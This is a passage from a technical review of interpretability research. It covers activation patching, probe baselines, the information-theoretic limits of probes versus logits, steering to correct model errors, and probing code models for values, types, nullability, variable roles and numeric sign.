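Even a patch in the residual stream can create a combination of values that never occurs naturally. Suppose a model's activations fill a disc of radius 1 centred on the origin. Both (1, 0) and (0, 1) are in the disc, but replacing the second coordinate of (1, 0) with that of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside it. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove that coordinate swaps can leave the natural range unless that range is a box aligned with the coordinates. They also measure such departures in three common intervention methods, including DAS.

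Departures from natural activations are often harmless, for instance if later layers don't use the unusual part. Grant and colleagues give an example of harmful departures. A network sorts activations of four numbers into classes A and B. One of its units calculates h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄ and passes the result on only if it is positive. The natural activations are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) for class A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) for class B. The unit calculates 0, 0, −1 and −2 for these, so it never passes anything on.

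A common way to turn B into A is to add the difference between the class averages, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). This changes (0, 0, 1, 0) into (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), for which the unit calculates 0.5. The network now answers A, as the researcher predicted, but only because of this unit, which plays no part in recognising real examples of A.

Researchers can check whether patched activations are unusual by comparing them with natural ones. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) does this with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an activation is from the average relative to the usual spread in each direction. It flags distances above 2 by default, but this threshold needs calibrating on unpatched activations because typical distances grow with the number of dimensions. In a normal distribution with 500 dimensions, a typical point has a distance of about 22.

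Grant and colleagues instead trained DAS to keep patched activations close to natural ones that have the intended values. In a synthetic test, their measure of how far patched activations depart from natural ones fell from 0.032 to 0.007, and patches still succeeded more than 99% of the time. The resulting directions also worked better on classes absent from training. A smaller departure makes a patch less likely to activate a normally silent unit, but doesn't rule it out.

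### What a success or a failure supports

A successful patch is good evidence that the model uses the patched activation for the inputs tested if the output changes to the specific value the researcher predicted, the activation stays within its normal range, and changes of the same size in other directions don't have the same effect. It doesn't show that the model computed the value, since patching can work just as well on a number copied from the prompt. When a steering vector is much larger than the natural differences between activations, its effect is evidence only that later layers can respond to that direction.

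How much a failed patch shows depends on whether other patches work at the same place. If replacing the whole vector changes the answer but replacing only the component along the probe's direction doesn't, the model uses something in the vector that the probe's direction misses. This could be the same variable along another direction, so a range of penalties or a direction from DAS is worth trying before concluding that the model ignores the variable. If replacing the whole vector fails too, the model may get the information from other positions, or it may not be able to do the task.

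If ablating a variable doesn't harm the model's output, training a new probe shows whether the ablation removed the variable. If it did, and random ablations of the same size harm the output, the model probably doesn't need the variable at that place for that output. Blocking several routes at once tests whether the model has copies of the variable elsewhere.

A failed intervention also means little unless the method could have succeeded. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) describes an attempt to steer a model's final answer along the direction that most changed a probe's reading. The steering failed a check of the apparatus, which made the result uninterpretable under rules fixed before the experiment. The paper therefore draws no conclusion from it about whether the model used the information the probe read.

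## Executed Python: the computed value or a number already in the prompt

In the chains of assignments, the right answer was always a digit from the prompt, so a probe could beat random guessing by picking one of those digits. Ordinary Python has the same problem. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, probed four code models for the final values of variables in real programs. The probes did about three times as well as guessing among all possible values, but about the same as guessing among the values in the prompt.

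The probes were scored on questions that the models had answered wrongly, so a probe that succeeds can't just be decoding the answer the model is about to give. Showing that the model had the right value and discarded it would require a stronger test.

### Guessing among the values in the prompt

Suppose a variable can hold any digit from 0 to 9, and the program is:

```
a = 4
b = 9
a = b
c = 1
```

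The final value of `a` is 9. A random guess among all ten digits is right 10% of the time. But the prompt contains only 4, 9 and 1, so a probe that detects which digits appear, without linking them to `a` or any other variable, can pick one of the three and be right 33% of the time, which is 3.3 times chance.

The present-set baseline is the accuracy of guessing at random among the candidate values in the prompt. If the prompt contains K candidates, including the right one, the baseline is 1/K. When K varies between programs, the baseline is the average of 1/K. For example, if half of the programs contain two candidates and half contain six, the baseline is 33%. Using the average K of four would give 25%, which is too low.

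The choice of baseline can change the conclusion. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-3B prompts that set KEY1 to one word and KEY2 to another, with 256 filler tokens after each, and then asked for KEY1. On trials where the model chose the wrong word, a linear probe identified the right one 74% of the time. They compared this with a chance level of about 2%, because the words came from a pool of about 50, and concluded that the model encoded the answer without using it.

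However, each prompt assigns only two of those words, so the present-set baseline is about 50%. The 74% is well above that, but the question always asks for the first value, so the probe could learn to pick the first word without linking it to a key. In a second task, one key receives three values in turn and the question asks for the first. The probe scored 35%, about the same as guessing one of the three. With 512 filler tokens, the score fell from 74% to 39% in the first task and from 35% to 12% in the second, both below the present-set baseline.

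### A lookup task with a control for copying

Ravulapalli and Chadha took their method from the earlier *Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026), which gave models a lookup task with nothing to compute. Each prompt paired eight nouns with eight action words from a pool of 25, continued with 64 random tokens, and asked for the word paired with one of the nouns. For each run, *Legible Failures* trained a probe on a third of 600 trials, chose the layer on another third and tested on the rest.

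Of the 16 models tested, 14 made enough mistakes to analyse. On those mistakes, the median probe accuracy was 29%, compared with 12.5% for guessing among the eight words. The average margin over the baseline was 19.6 points.

To check that the probes were decoding the pairings, Ravulapalli and colleagues kept the eight pairs fixed and asked about each noun in turn. A probe that detects only which words are present, or which came last, would give the same answer for all eight nouns and be right once. The probes beat that rate by 37 points on average, and did so on 15 of the 16 models, so the activations contain something specific to the noun in the question. This control covers all trials, not just the model's mistakes, but it rules out the simplest kinds of copying.

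The method worked less well when a later instruction overwrote a pairing. The probe was then right on about 31% of Pythia-1.4B's mistakes, near the present-set baseline for that version of the task. Adding the overwriting rule to the prompt didn't help the model. The method may also work poorly on Python, where programs often overwrite variables.

### Real programs, boxes and return values

For the Python experiment, Ravulapalli and Chadha ran the reference solutions from MBPP and HumanEval, two collections of short programming problems, under a tracer that records each variable's value. The models gave the right final value 70 to 75% of the time.

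Guessing at random among all possible values would be correct 10% of the time (vocabulary chance). Ravulapalli and Chadha set a threshold of twice that before the experiment, and probes on three of the four models passed it, with about 28 to 37% accuracy. But each prompt contained only about three candidate values, and guessing among those would be correct about 31% of the time (the present-set baseline). The probes scored 0.9 to 1.2 times this baseline, and the 95% confidence interval for every model included it.

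The probes predicted the executed value 25% of the time and the most recent value 12% of the time, so they weren't simply reading the most recent one. But 25% is below 31%, so this doesn't show that they identified the right value.

The result is therefore not good evidence that the computed value was present, but it is also only weak evidence that the value was absent. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Shalev Merin, 2026) showed how easily an ordinary probe can miss a number. Shalev Merin made groups of ten maths questions that differed in a single digit, so any difference between the activations at the end of the prompt had to come from that digit. In Ouro-1.4B, a model that runs its layers up to four times, a probe that compared questions within a group read the digit with 92 to 97% accuracy. An ordinary probe, given one question at a time, reached 15 to 23%, where chance is 10%.

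On the boxes task that Tang and colleagues studied, Ravulapalli and Chadha's probes recovered the initial contents with 54 to 87% accuracy and the updated contents with 0 to 29%. The probes were reading where the prompt first put each object, not where it ended up. This fits Tang and colleagues' finding that models don't keep a running record of what each box contains.

*Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) scores models' answers about a box's contents separately by how many operations affect that box, because when there are none, copying the initial description gives the right answer. An average over all boxes would have hidden this difference, and the same is true for probes. If no operation touched the queried box in 60% of the prompts, a probe that read only the initial description would be right about the current contents at least 60% of the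 time.

The last of these tests used CRUXEval-O, the output-prediction task of the *CRUXEval* benchmark (2024), in which the model reads a short Python function and an input and must predict the return value. Ravulapalli and Chadha had planned to analyse at least 40 wrong answers per model but got only 7 to 12. If a probe gets 3 out of 10 right, the 95% interval is about 11 to 60%, which is compatible with both guessing and considerable success. With 12 out of 40, it would be about 18 to 45%.

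None of the four models passed the test fixed in advance, but Ravulapalli and Chadha attribute this to too little data and do not conclude that the return values were absent. Across all the answers, the activations again contained much more information about the prompt than about the result. At the position where the answer should begin, probes recovered the input at 12.7 to 16.0 times chance and the return value at 2.7 to 5.1 times chance.

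Wrong answers will become scarcer as models improve. In 2024, the best open models got 44% of CRUXEval-O right. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) describes a later experiment in which training on records of running Python programs raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score from 44.6% to 73.9%. Harder programs would produce more mistakes, but the return values also need to be varied. Many of the return values that did not appear in the prompt were empty lists, empty strings or true/false values, which a probe can guess without information about the program.

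### Tracked values: a success that is hard to interpret

Ravulapalli and Chadha had one clear success with program state, in a task where six models had to track a variable's value through Python programs. When the models answered incorrectly, probes recovered the correct value at 5.8 to 9.3 times the 1/K baseline, and 5.5 times as often as they recovered the most recent value.

The paper doesn't give K for this task. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so a score of 9.3 times the baseline requires at least ten candidates. If there were exactly ten, the probes' accuracy would range from 58 to 93%. By either measure, these results are much stronger evidence that the right value is present than those from the experiment on MBPP and HumanEval.

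It is less clear that the models computed the value. Ravulapalli and Chadha say that the right value is absent from the surface of the prompt, because finding it requires following the program. But if the number doesn't appear in the prompt, guessing among the numbers that do is never right, and 1/K is the wrong baseline for copying. They may mean that the number appears but not beside the variable's name, as the 9 does for `a` in the program above. An example program would settle this, but the paper doesn't print one. If the number is absent, the probe might still be computing it from the inputs, instead of reading a value the model computed, like the earlier probe that subtracted 5.

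Experiments on arithmetic avoid the first of these doubts. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) asked Gemma 2 2B for sums such as 327 + 471 and probed it for the first digit of the right answer. They chose the questions so that the model got about half of them wrong. In late layers, several kinds of probe were right more than 90% of the time, so they must have been right on at least about 80% of the model's mistakes.

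Sun and colleagues also considered whether the probes were doing the addition. At layer 5, probes recovered the digits of both numbers with 88 to 100% accuracy, but probes for the sum succeeded only at much later layers. If the probes had been adding the two numbers, they should have recovered the sum at layer 5. Sun and colleagues cautiously conclude that the activations contain partial, noisy information about the sum and the probes refine it. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) reports something similar for counting. In Llama-3.2, a linear probe recovered the correct number of repeated words at the same layer where the wrong answer formed.

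A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and normally outputs the token with the highest one. For the tracked Python values, the probe did not beat the model's own logits in any of the six models. The value the probe recovered was the model's second choice at rates of 0.29 to 0.41, so in many cases the model still had the right value but ranked it just below a wrong one.

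### Why a correct probe does not show discarded information

Ravulapalli and Chadha explain why a probe can be right every time the model is wrong even if all the information in the activation reaches the output.

Let Z be the right answer, R the final activation just before the output layer, S the logits of the candidate answers, and Ẑ the candidate with the highest logit. The model calculates S from R, and Ẑ from S. Neither step can add information about Z, a principle known as the data-processing inequality. If H(Z | X) is the uncertainty about Z that remains when we know X, then

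H(Z | R) ≤ H(Z | S) ≤ H(Z | Ẑ).

The gap between the first two terms is the information the model loses when it turns its activation into logits, and the gap between the last two is the information it loses by reporting only its top choice. Comparing a probe with the model's answer measures both gaps together, so a large difference might come entirely from reporting only the top choice.

Their counterexample has two equally likely answers, 0 and 1. The activation is the right answer, R = Z, and the two logits are S = (0, Z − 2).

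| Right answer | Activation | Logit for 0 | Logit for 1 | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 (wrong) |

The model always answers 0, so it is wrong half of the time. A probe on the activation gives the correct answer in every one of those cases, but so does the second logit, which is −2 when the correct answer is 0 and −1 when it is 1. The uncertainty about the correct answer is zero given either the activation R or the logits S, and one bit given the model's answer Ẑ. Adding 1.5 to the second logit would make every answer correct.

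A real model behaves much like this. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) tested Qwen3-0.6B on whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half of them did, but the model answered "yes" every time. A linear probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964. The logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no", which requires no probe training, had an AUC of 0.887. This difference was always positive but usually larger for valid conclusions. Raising the cut-off above zero increased the model's accuracy from 50% to 81%. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the probe's AUC advantage over the logit difference shrank to 0.008.

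The logits did less well in another of their tests, in which an ant moves around a grid and the model judges a statement about where it ends up. This task is close to tracking a program's state. On short paths, the difference between the logits had an AUC of 0.59 and the probe 0.70. On long paths, both were close to chance. *Inside-Out* (2025) also reports a gap for factual questions, where its probes ranked right answers above wrong ones better than every output-based score it tried, including the model's own judgement of whether an answer was true.

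Karim and colleagues also use the data-processing inequality to argue that the information was "present but not used". But they measure the information a model uses by its top choice among the candidates, so their argument doesn't distinguish a model that loses the answer from one that ranks it second.

A fairer test trains one decoder on the activations and another on the logits. Ravulapalli and Chadha ran this test on the lookup task with Pythia-1.4B, using six pairs per prompt and different wording for training and testing. On the fully trained model's 193 mistakes, the two decoders had almost the same log loss, an error measure that penalises confident wrong predictions. The activation decoder was right 14.0% of the time and the logit decoder 18.1%.

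This is weak evidence that the logits keep everything, because neither decoder was clearly better than guessing among the six words, which would be right 16.7% of the time, so there was little room for their results to differ. In a separate experiment, another probe, at a layer chosen in advance, recovered the right word on 95% of the same model's mistakes. These decoders may have done so badly because of the new wording or the small number of training examples (20 per word).

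### Steering towards the probe's answer

If the probe knows better than the model, researchers can try to correct the model with it. Ravulapalli and colleagues did this on the lookup task with what they call self-gated steering. They first averaged the activations for each answer word. When the model was about to say word e and the probe read word p, they changed the activation to

h′ = h + α‖h‖ · (μ_p − μ_e) / ‖μ_p − μ_e‖,

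where μ_p and μ_e are the averages for the two words, ‖h‖ is the length of the activation, and α = 0.5. If the probe agrees with the model, they add nothing. The method doesn't need to know the right answer, so it could in principle run while a model is in use.

Accuracy rose on all eight models, by 16.8 points on average. On Pythia-1.4B it rose from 32% to 75%. Steering towards the probe's word repaired 67% of that model's mistakes, while steering the same distance in a random direction repaired 8%. Two models that were already right almost 90% of the time gained 2 points or less. Of the other six, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, a model trained on code, gained the least, 4 points. Even steering towards the right answer repaired only 18% of its mistakes, so a better probe wouldn't have helped much.

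Steering is weak evidence of what a model normally uses, as a later result illustrates. Early in Pythia-1.4B's training, steering towards the right answer corrected 239 of 298 mistakes, but steering towards the probe's answer corrected only 56. The researchers supplied the right answer, so the 239 corrections show that later layers respond to steering, not that the model already had the answer.

### The wrong-content control

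*Legible Failures* also tested a version of the repair that changes the prompt. The researchers read the answer with a probe and wrote it into the prompt just before the question, which raised accuracy by 20.5 points on average over six models. To check whether the content or just the extra reminder helped, they repeated the experiment with a wrong word in the same format. Accuracy fell in all 18 runs (three for each model), by 9.6 points on average, so the content mattered.

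DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B's gain, from 28% to 69%, is hard to explain, though. In the main experiment, with the same number of pairs and filler tokens, the probe was right on only 14% of that model's mistakes. Fixing all the mistakes where the probe was right would bring accuracy to about 38%. Either the probe did far better in this separate set of runs, or the reminder helped even when its content was wrong.

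Karim and colleagues repaired their models in a similar way, by repeating the correct pairing every 128 tokens. With 1,024 filler tokens, Qwen2.5-3B went from 0 to 399 correct answers out of 400. Their code can also insert wrong or irrelevant pairings, but the paper reports results only for correct ones.

The control failed on executed Python. Ravulapalli and Chadha expected wrong values to make the models worse, as in the 18 earlier runs, but wrong values repaired some mistakes on every model. On the model with the cleanest results, a DeepSeek model, the probe's values repaired 49% of the mistakes and wrong values repaired 33%, so most of the benefit may not depend on what the probe found.

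The small number of candidates may be part of the reason. A model that drops its wrong answer and picks another value from the prompt at random is right half of the time when the prompt has three values, but only one time in seven when it has eight. A repair rate also leaves out right answers that become wrong, and the paper doesn't report how many did so because of the wrong values. The accuracy figures from the 18 earlier runs do reflect such changes, because they cover all the trials.

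### What a test of computed values would need

Ravulapalli and Chadha say a decisive test needs values that don't appear in the prompt, enough wrong answers, and a comparison with a decoder trained on the logits. Even that test wouldn't show that the model computed the value. Shalev Merin found that every token he varied left a trace at the end of the prompt, including a colour word in an irrelevant sentence, so a probe there could compute the value itself from traces of the inputs.

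He proposes three further checks. The simplest is to train the same linear probe on the inputs alone, with a separate yes/no feature for each possible digit in each place. He calls this probe's score the copy ceiling, because a probe on the activation can't beat it if the activation only holds separate copies of a and b. This extends the reasoning behind the sign-of-a-product test to any value.

Beating the ceiling shows that the model combined the inputs, but perhaps not in the way the program requires. So the next check uses pairs of problems that differ only in whether they add or subtract. If the model has computed the result, the sum should account for more of the variation in activations on addition problems, and the difference for more on subtraction problems. Jin and Rinard changed the meaning of the robot's commands only in the probe's labels, while this check changes the operation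 the model reads.

The final check is to patch the directions that encode the result, after removing any part that overlaps with the copied inputs. On two-step arithmetic problems, patching changed the answer in 28 to 35% of cases without this removal and in only 1 to 3% with it, so almost all of the apparent effect had come from copies of the inputs.

The check did succeed when Shalev Merin asked Qwen2.5-7B for the capital of the country in which a given city lies, so that the model needed the country but never wrote it. Patching the country's directions at an earlier token changed the answer 79 percentage points more often than patching random directions. At the last token of the prompt, a probe could read the country with 92 to 100% accuracy from layer 12 onwards, but replacing the whole activation there changed nothing. These tests covered arithmetic and facts, and no one has yet run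 them on the Python tasks.

Other researchers can't fully check the Python results yet. Ravulapalli and Chadha say that their public repository holds an earlier version of the analysis, without the revised code and corrected figures. The saved steering results are not public, nor are the activations and logits from the comparison of decoders. The release also lacks the code behind some of their probe results for the OLMo-2 models, so readers can't check how they chose those probes' layers. For the prompt-repair experiment on the lookup task, only a summary of each run remains, not the records of individual trials. The paper reports most results on program state as ranges across unnamed models, so readers can't tell whether the models with readable tracked values are the same ones in which the probes failed to find executed values.

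## Nullability, types, roles and numeric sign in pretrained code models

The probes for exact values on MBPP and HumanEval did about as well as guessing among the values in the prompt. Probes on pretrained models have had more success with abstract properties, such as whether a variable can be null, what type it has and what role it plays in the program. But literals, type annotations and names often reveal these properties, so a probe's success may only show that the model's activations encode the program text.

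### Nullability

A variable is nullable if it may hold an empty value, such as `None` in Python, instead of an ordinary one. Code that uses such a variable without checking it can crash:

```
def find(users, name):
    for user in users:
        if user.name == name:
            return user
    return None

match = find(users, "Ada")
print(match.age)
```

The last line fails if no user is called Ada. Nothing in the last two lines shows this, so a reader has to follow the return value from `find` to `match`.

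Tondwalkar and Sanchez-Stern (2025) built a benchmark of 15 programs to test whether models understand how nullability flows through a program, and ran it on models of various sizes at various stages of training. The models learned to handle nullable values within a local scope before they learned to follow nullability across a program. Handling them locally satisfies many of the Python type checker's requirements.

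They then extracted an internal representation of nullability and trained a probe that marks each use of a variable as nullable or not. Models developed this representation with greater size and longer training. As with the Karel model, this trend alone is weak evidence that the models use what the probe reads.

The probe is evidence that information about nullability is present in the model's activations. dmodel argues that models must understand nullability because they write code that handles it. That is a good reason to expect models to use some information about nullability, but it doesn't show that they use the probe's direction. The study's main findings come from completions and probe readings, not from changing activations. A researcher could test whether the model uses the probe's direction by replacing the activation's component along it at `match` with the component from a version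 of the program in which `find` never returns `None`. If the model uses that direction, it should become less likely to write `if match is None`.

### Types that the text already states

In *TypeProbe*, Gorgone and Carcassi (2026) probed two code models, SantaCoder-1.1B and CodeLlama-7B, for eight types: strings, Booleans, integers, floating-point numbers and lists of each. They generated 90,000 programs in three versions: Java, Python with type annotations and Python without them. Each program contains a call with part of the function's name missing, such as `y = f_(n)`, and two functions that could fill the gap, only one of which accepts the type of `n`. The models receive the code on both sides of the gap, and the probes use the activation at the token where the model would start to fill it.

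The probes predicted which function fits, the type of the argument `n`, and the type of the result `y`. The table gives the selectivity, in percentage points, of probes trained and tested on the same version of the programs.

| Version | Model | Function (maximum 50) | Argument type (maximum 87.5) | Result type (maximum 87.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java | CodeLlama | 50 | 87 | 91 |
| | SantaCoder | 47 | 87 | 83 |
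| Annotated Python | CodeLlama | 47 | 86 | 83 |
| | SantaCoder | 43 | 86 | 79 |
| Python without annotations | CodeLlama | 12 | 84 | 44 |
| | SantaCoder | 4 | 85 | 40 |

Selectivity means less here than it did for Hewitt and Liang, because Gorgone and Carcassi gave each example its own random label. The control probes had no pattern to memorise, so they stayed near chance. Selectivity is therefore roughly accuracy minus chance, where chance is 50% for the function and 12.5% for the types. The 91 is above the stated maximum, so that control probe must have scored below chance. Gorgone and Carcassi consider their control a reasonable approximation because they randomised names and literals separately in every example.

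Probes decoded the argument's type almost perfectly even without annotations. But a line such as `n = 30328` shows that `n` is an integer, and quotation marks or square brackets identify strings and lists, so the model only has to carry this information to the gap.

Finding the result type takes more work without annotations, because the model has to match the argument to a function and work out what that function returns. In Java, the type is written just before the call, as in `int y = f_(n)`, and the probes did well. In Python without annotations, their accuracy was only about 52 to 56%.

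That is far above the 12.5% expected from guessing among eight types, but only two functions are available. A probe that could detect both return types and picked one at random would be right at least half of the time. Its accuracy would be about 56% if the return types were chosen independently, because they would then match in one program out of eight. The function probes support this explanation, because they identified the right function only about 54 to 62% of the time on the same programs. So there is little evidence that the models had computed the result type of these calls.

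### What transfer between languages adds

Gorgone and Carcassi also trained probes on one version of the programs and tested them on another. For the argument's type, probes trained on Java had a selectivity of 73 on unannotated Python with CodeLlama and 64 with SantaCoder. Probes trained on unannotated Python had a selectivity of 47 on Java with CodeLlama and 73 with SantaCoder. The versions share no names or exact values, so the probes can't have succeeded by memorising them.

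Transfer is evidence that the models encode types along similar directions in Python and Java. It is weaker evidence that they abstract away from the text, since integers such as 666 look the same in both languages and strings have quotation marks in both. Lists are a better test because `["a", "b"]` in Python becomes `Arrays.asList("a", "b")` in Java. SantaCoder's probes still distinguished most list types after transfer.

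CodeLlama probes for the result type, trained on unannotated Python, scored higher on annotated Python (74) than on new unannotated programs (44). They had apparently found a direction for the result type whose signal is much clearer when an annotation states the type.

To test the influence of names, Gorgone and Carcassi renamed every variable after a wrong type, so that an integer might be called `var_str`. In unannotated Python, selectivity for the argument's type fell from 84 to 61 with CodeLlama and from 85 to 76 with SantaCoder, so the probes still recovered much of the type information despite the misleading names. The probes had trained only on programs with ordinary names, so the fall could mean that the type became less clear in the activations, or that its encoding changed in a way a new probe could learn.

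Gorgone and Carcassi say that their probes cannot prove a causal role and suggest activation patching as a next step. Their task is well suited to patching because, if the model uses the argument's type to choose the function, patching in a different type from a donor program should make it choose the other function.

### Steering a model back to the right type

Lucchetti and Guha (2025), in *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering*, changed activations but used no probe. They asked five models to fill in missing type annotations in real Python and TypeScript programs. They began with annotations that a model predicted correctly, then edited the program until the prediction became wrong. The edits renamed variables or types, or removed other annotations, without changing what the program does. In one case, renaming the argument `config` to `__tmp0` made a model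 predict `Repository` instead of `dict`.

From hundreds of such pairs, they calculated a steering vector for each layer:

v = average of [h(original program) − h(edited program)],

where h is the activation at the last token before the missing type. They then added v to five neighbouring layers while the model read new edited programs. Each test set had 100 programs that the model got wrong, so accuracy without steering was zero.

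Steering in the middle layers corrected 50 to 60% of the TypeScript predictions when all kinds of edits were combined, and up to 80% when the only edits were renamed types. Random vectors did much worse, and putting two solved examples in the prompt almost always did much worse too.

The same vector restored many different types, so it can't simply be pushing the model towards one popular type. No type was the right answer more than four times in a test set, so a vector that always produced the same type could fix at most 4% of the mistakes. The information about which type was right must have come from the program or from the model's memory of similar code, and the model could still use it after the edits had led it to predict the wrong type.

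Vectors built from TypeScript worked almost as well on Python, and vice versa. So they probably don't mainly promote the type names of one language, since the string type is `string` in TypeScript and `str` in Python. Lucchetti and Guha conclude that the models have a type-prediction mechanism for both languages, and that the edits stop it from activating.

Another explanation is that the vector makes the later layers process oddly named code as if it were ordinary code. That effect would also transfer between languages. The original files were in most of the models' training data, so some of the restored answers may be memorized. One could test this explanation by building a vector from edited programs that the model still got right. If that vector repaired as many mistakes, it would be hard to argue that the original vector activates type prediction in particular.

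Steering also worked less well when the model's wrong answer still passed the type checker, for instance `dict` instead of the more precise `Config`. Across models, languages and kinds of edit, steering accuracy had a correlation of −0.69 with the share of such answers. Lucchetti and Guha say the vector enables type prediction but doesn't control how precise the type is.

This experiment doesn't show that models use the directions Gorgone and Carcassi's probes found. Those probes separate one type from another, while the steering vector separates programs the model handles correctly from edited ones it doesn't.

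### Roles such as counter and accumulator

A variable's role is the job it does in a program. *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (Vasson, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) uses eleven roles that Sajaniemi defined in research on how people understand programs. A "stepper", such as a loop counter, moves through a predictable sequence. A "gatherer" accumulates values, and a "most-wanted holder" keeps the best value so far.

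Vasson and colleagues wrote rules that detect these roles from a program's structure and applied them to 126,926 source files in five languages. Their test set contained 4,238 pairs of variables. Each pair had one variable with a given role and one without it, matched by language and kind of declaration. They trained linear probes on the residual streams of five general-purpose models with 2 to 12 billion parameters.

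The probes distinguished variables that had a given role from those that did not, with an average AUC of about 0.91. But programmers tend to call an accumulator `total` and a counter `i`, so a classifier could learn roles from names alone. Vasson and colleagues trained two baselines on short character sequences, one using only the variable's name and the other using the code before the probed position. The code baseline did well on some roles. For the most-wanted holder, its average precision (a ranking score where chance is 0.5) was 0.90, compared with 0.95 for the probe.

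They then gave the tested variables neutral names. On these pairs, the name baseline's AUC fell from 0.602 to 0.492, which is about chance. The probes lost 0.6 to 1.7 points and still scored about 0.88. So the probes weren't relying mainly on the variable's own name, although other names and comments in the code could still help them.

Another test changed the role and kept the name. For example, take this program:

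```
total = 0
for x in data:
    total += x
```

If we change `+=` to `=`, the variable holds only the latest value, but it is still called `total`. Vasson and colleagues compared 1,698 programs with edited versions in which the variable had lost its role. The probes gave the original a higher score in 81 to 88% of pairs, compared with 75% for the code baseline and 50% for the name baseline, since the name was the same in both versions.

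However, the probes still assigned the old role to 68–71% of the edited variables. The edit usually lowered the score, but not enough to change the decision. The probes therefore respond to what the variable does, but much of the score comes from surrounding code that makes both versions look like an accumulator.

The probe's position also matters, because the model reads `total` in `total += x` before it reaches the `+=`. At one of the layers tested, probes at the name favored the original program in only 50 to 59% of pairs, compared with 79 to 92% at the end of the statement. For the main results, Vasson and colleagues inserted the name again after the statement and probed there. The role is present in the model's activations soon after the operation that determines it. The probes' advantage over the code baseline suggests that the model has combined information from several parts of the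 program, though a better text classifier might narrow that advantage.

### Changing the role of a variable the model writes

To test whether models use role information, Vasson and colleagues had three Gemma models solve MBPP programming problems and intervened while the models wrote the code. They mostly used single sparse-autoencoder features associated with a role rather than the probes' directions. To induce a role, they added the feature's direction at each generated token. In Gemma 2 2B, this produced the intended role in only 10 to 19% of eligible cases.

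To suppress a role, they changed the weights so that no layer could write along the feature's direction. The role often disappeared, but few of the programs that lost it passed their tests:

| Model | Role disappeared | Role disappeared and the new program passed its tests | Programs passed both before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 41 of 91 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72 of 109 | 4 | 3 |
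| Gemma 3 12B | 131 of 187 | 15 | 13 |

Removing random features changed the role and left a program that passed about as often as removing the role features did. The rates differed by 1.3 to 3.7 percentage points, and every confidence interval for the difference included zero. In Gemma 2 2B, removing the most-wanted-holder feature always eliminated the role, but so did removing at least one of the random features.

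In a smaller experiment, Vasson and colleagues compared the probes' directions with the features' directions and chose the strength of each intervention to preserve correctness. The best strength was zero in ten of the eleven combinations of model and role that they completed.

These results give little reason to think that the directions control roles specifically. They are weaker evidence about whether models use roles when reading code. The probes detect a role after the code has established it, while the interventions are meant to make the model write code with that role. A model could use the role of `total` to predict what follows a loop without using the same direction to decide whether to write an accumulator. The features, with AUCs of 0.72 to 0.78, were also much worse than the probes at recognising roles, so some of the failures may come from a poor choice of direction.

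### When the name and the code disagree

The neutral names show that role probes don't depend much on a variable's own name. Names can still affect a model's predictions and change its activations elsewhere in the program. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 45 short Python functions, each in three versions. In the original, the code and the names or comments agree. In the second, a name or comment is misleading, for instance with "odd" in place of "even". In the third, the code changes instead, for instance from `x % 2 == 0` to `x % 2 == 1`.

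They asked four models to predict the output of each function:

| Model | Names and code agree | Misleading name or comment | Changed code |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 88.9% | 44.4% | 42.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.4% | 64.4% | 44.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 73.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.8% | 35.6% | 33.3% |

Many of the wrong answers were the ones that the misleading name or comment suggested, and these made up to 49% of all responses. The size of the effect is not typical of ordinary code, because Abdelsalam and colleagues kept only functions where the conflict affected at least one of the models.

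They then patched the residual stream between two versions of a function, one token and one layer at a time. A score of 1 means the patch moved the model's preference fully to the other version's answer. As in the chains of assignments, two kinds of patch were bound to work. Patches at the changed word or code in early layers had a median score of 1.01, and patches at the last token in late layers had a median score of 1.00.

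The middle layers are more informative. In one example with Qwen2.5, the two versions differed only in whether they said "even" or "odd", but patching the later token `0`, in the code that checks for even numbers, also shifted the answer. The `0` was the same in both versions, so its activation must have carried information from the changed word that the model used. Across all runs, such tokens had a median score of 0.52, but Abdelsalam and colleagues raised this median by counting only tokens that scored at least 0.3.

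This affects how to interpret a probe at any token in the code. A probe at the `0` might seem to show that the model has analysed the check, when the activation partly reflects the function's name. Patching alone can't rule this out, because the model does use information from the name. To test whether a model computes a property from the code, a researcher has to vary the names and the code independently, so that the names don't predict the right answer.

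### Numeric sign

No published study appears to have probed a pretrained code model for the sign or size of a numeric variable and then patched its activations. The closest probing result is on plain subtraction. *Can LLMs subtract numbers?* (Jobanputra, Walter and colleagues, 2025) found that several general language models subtract well when the answer is positive but rarely write the minus sign when it is negative. OLMo-2-13B got negative answers right 3.7% of the time, or 95.6% if the sign is ignored.

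Jobanputra and colleagues trained linear probes on the final layer of three other models to predict whether the answer should be negative. The probes were 100% accurate on Gemma-2 9B and Qwen3-8B and more than 99% accurate on Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers conclude that the models represent the sign internally but often fail to output it.

The sign is present, but the probe may be doing the subtraction, as in the worked example with b = a − 5. The copy ceiling for this task is 100%, because a linear classifier given only a and b can determine which is larger.

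The probes also don't show that the models discarded the sign, because Jobanputra and colleagues compared the probes' results with the models' written answers, not with their logits. Instruction-tuned versions of the same three models gave the right negative answer 91 to 100% of the time, but that doesn't show whether the pretrained versions had already computed the sign.

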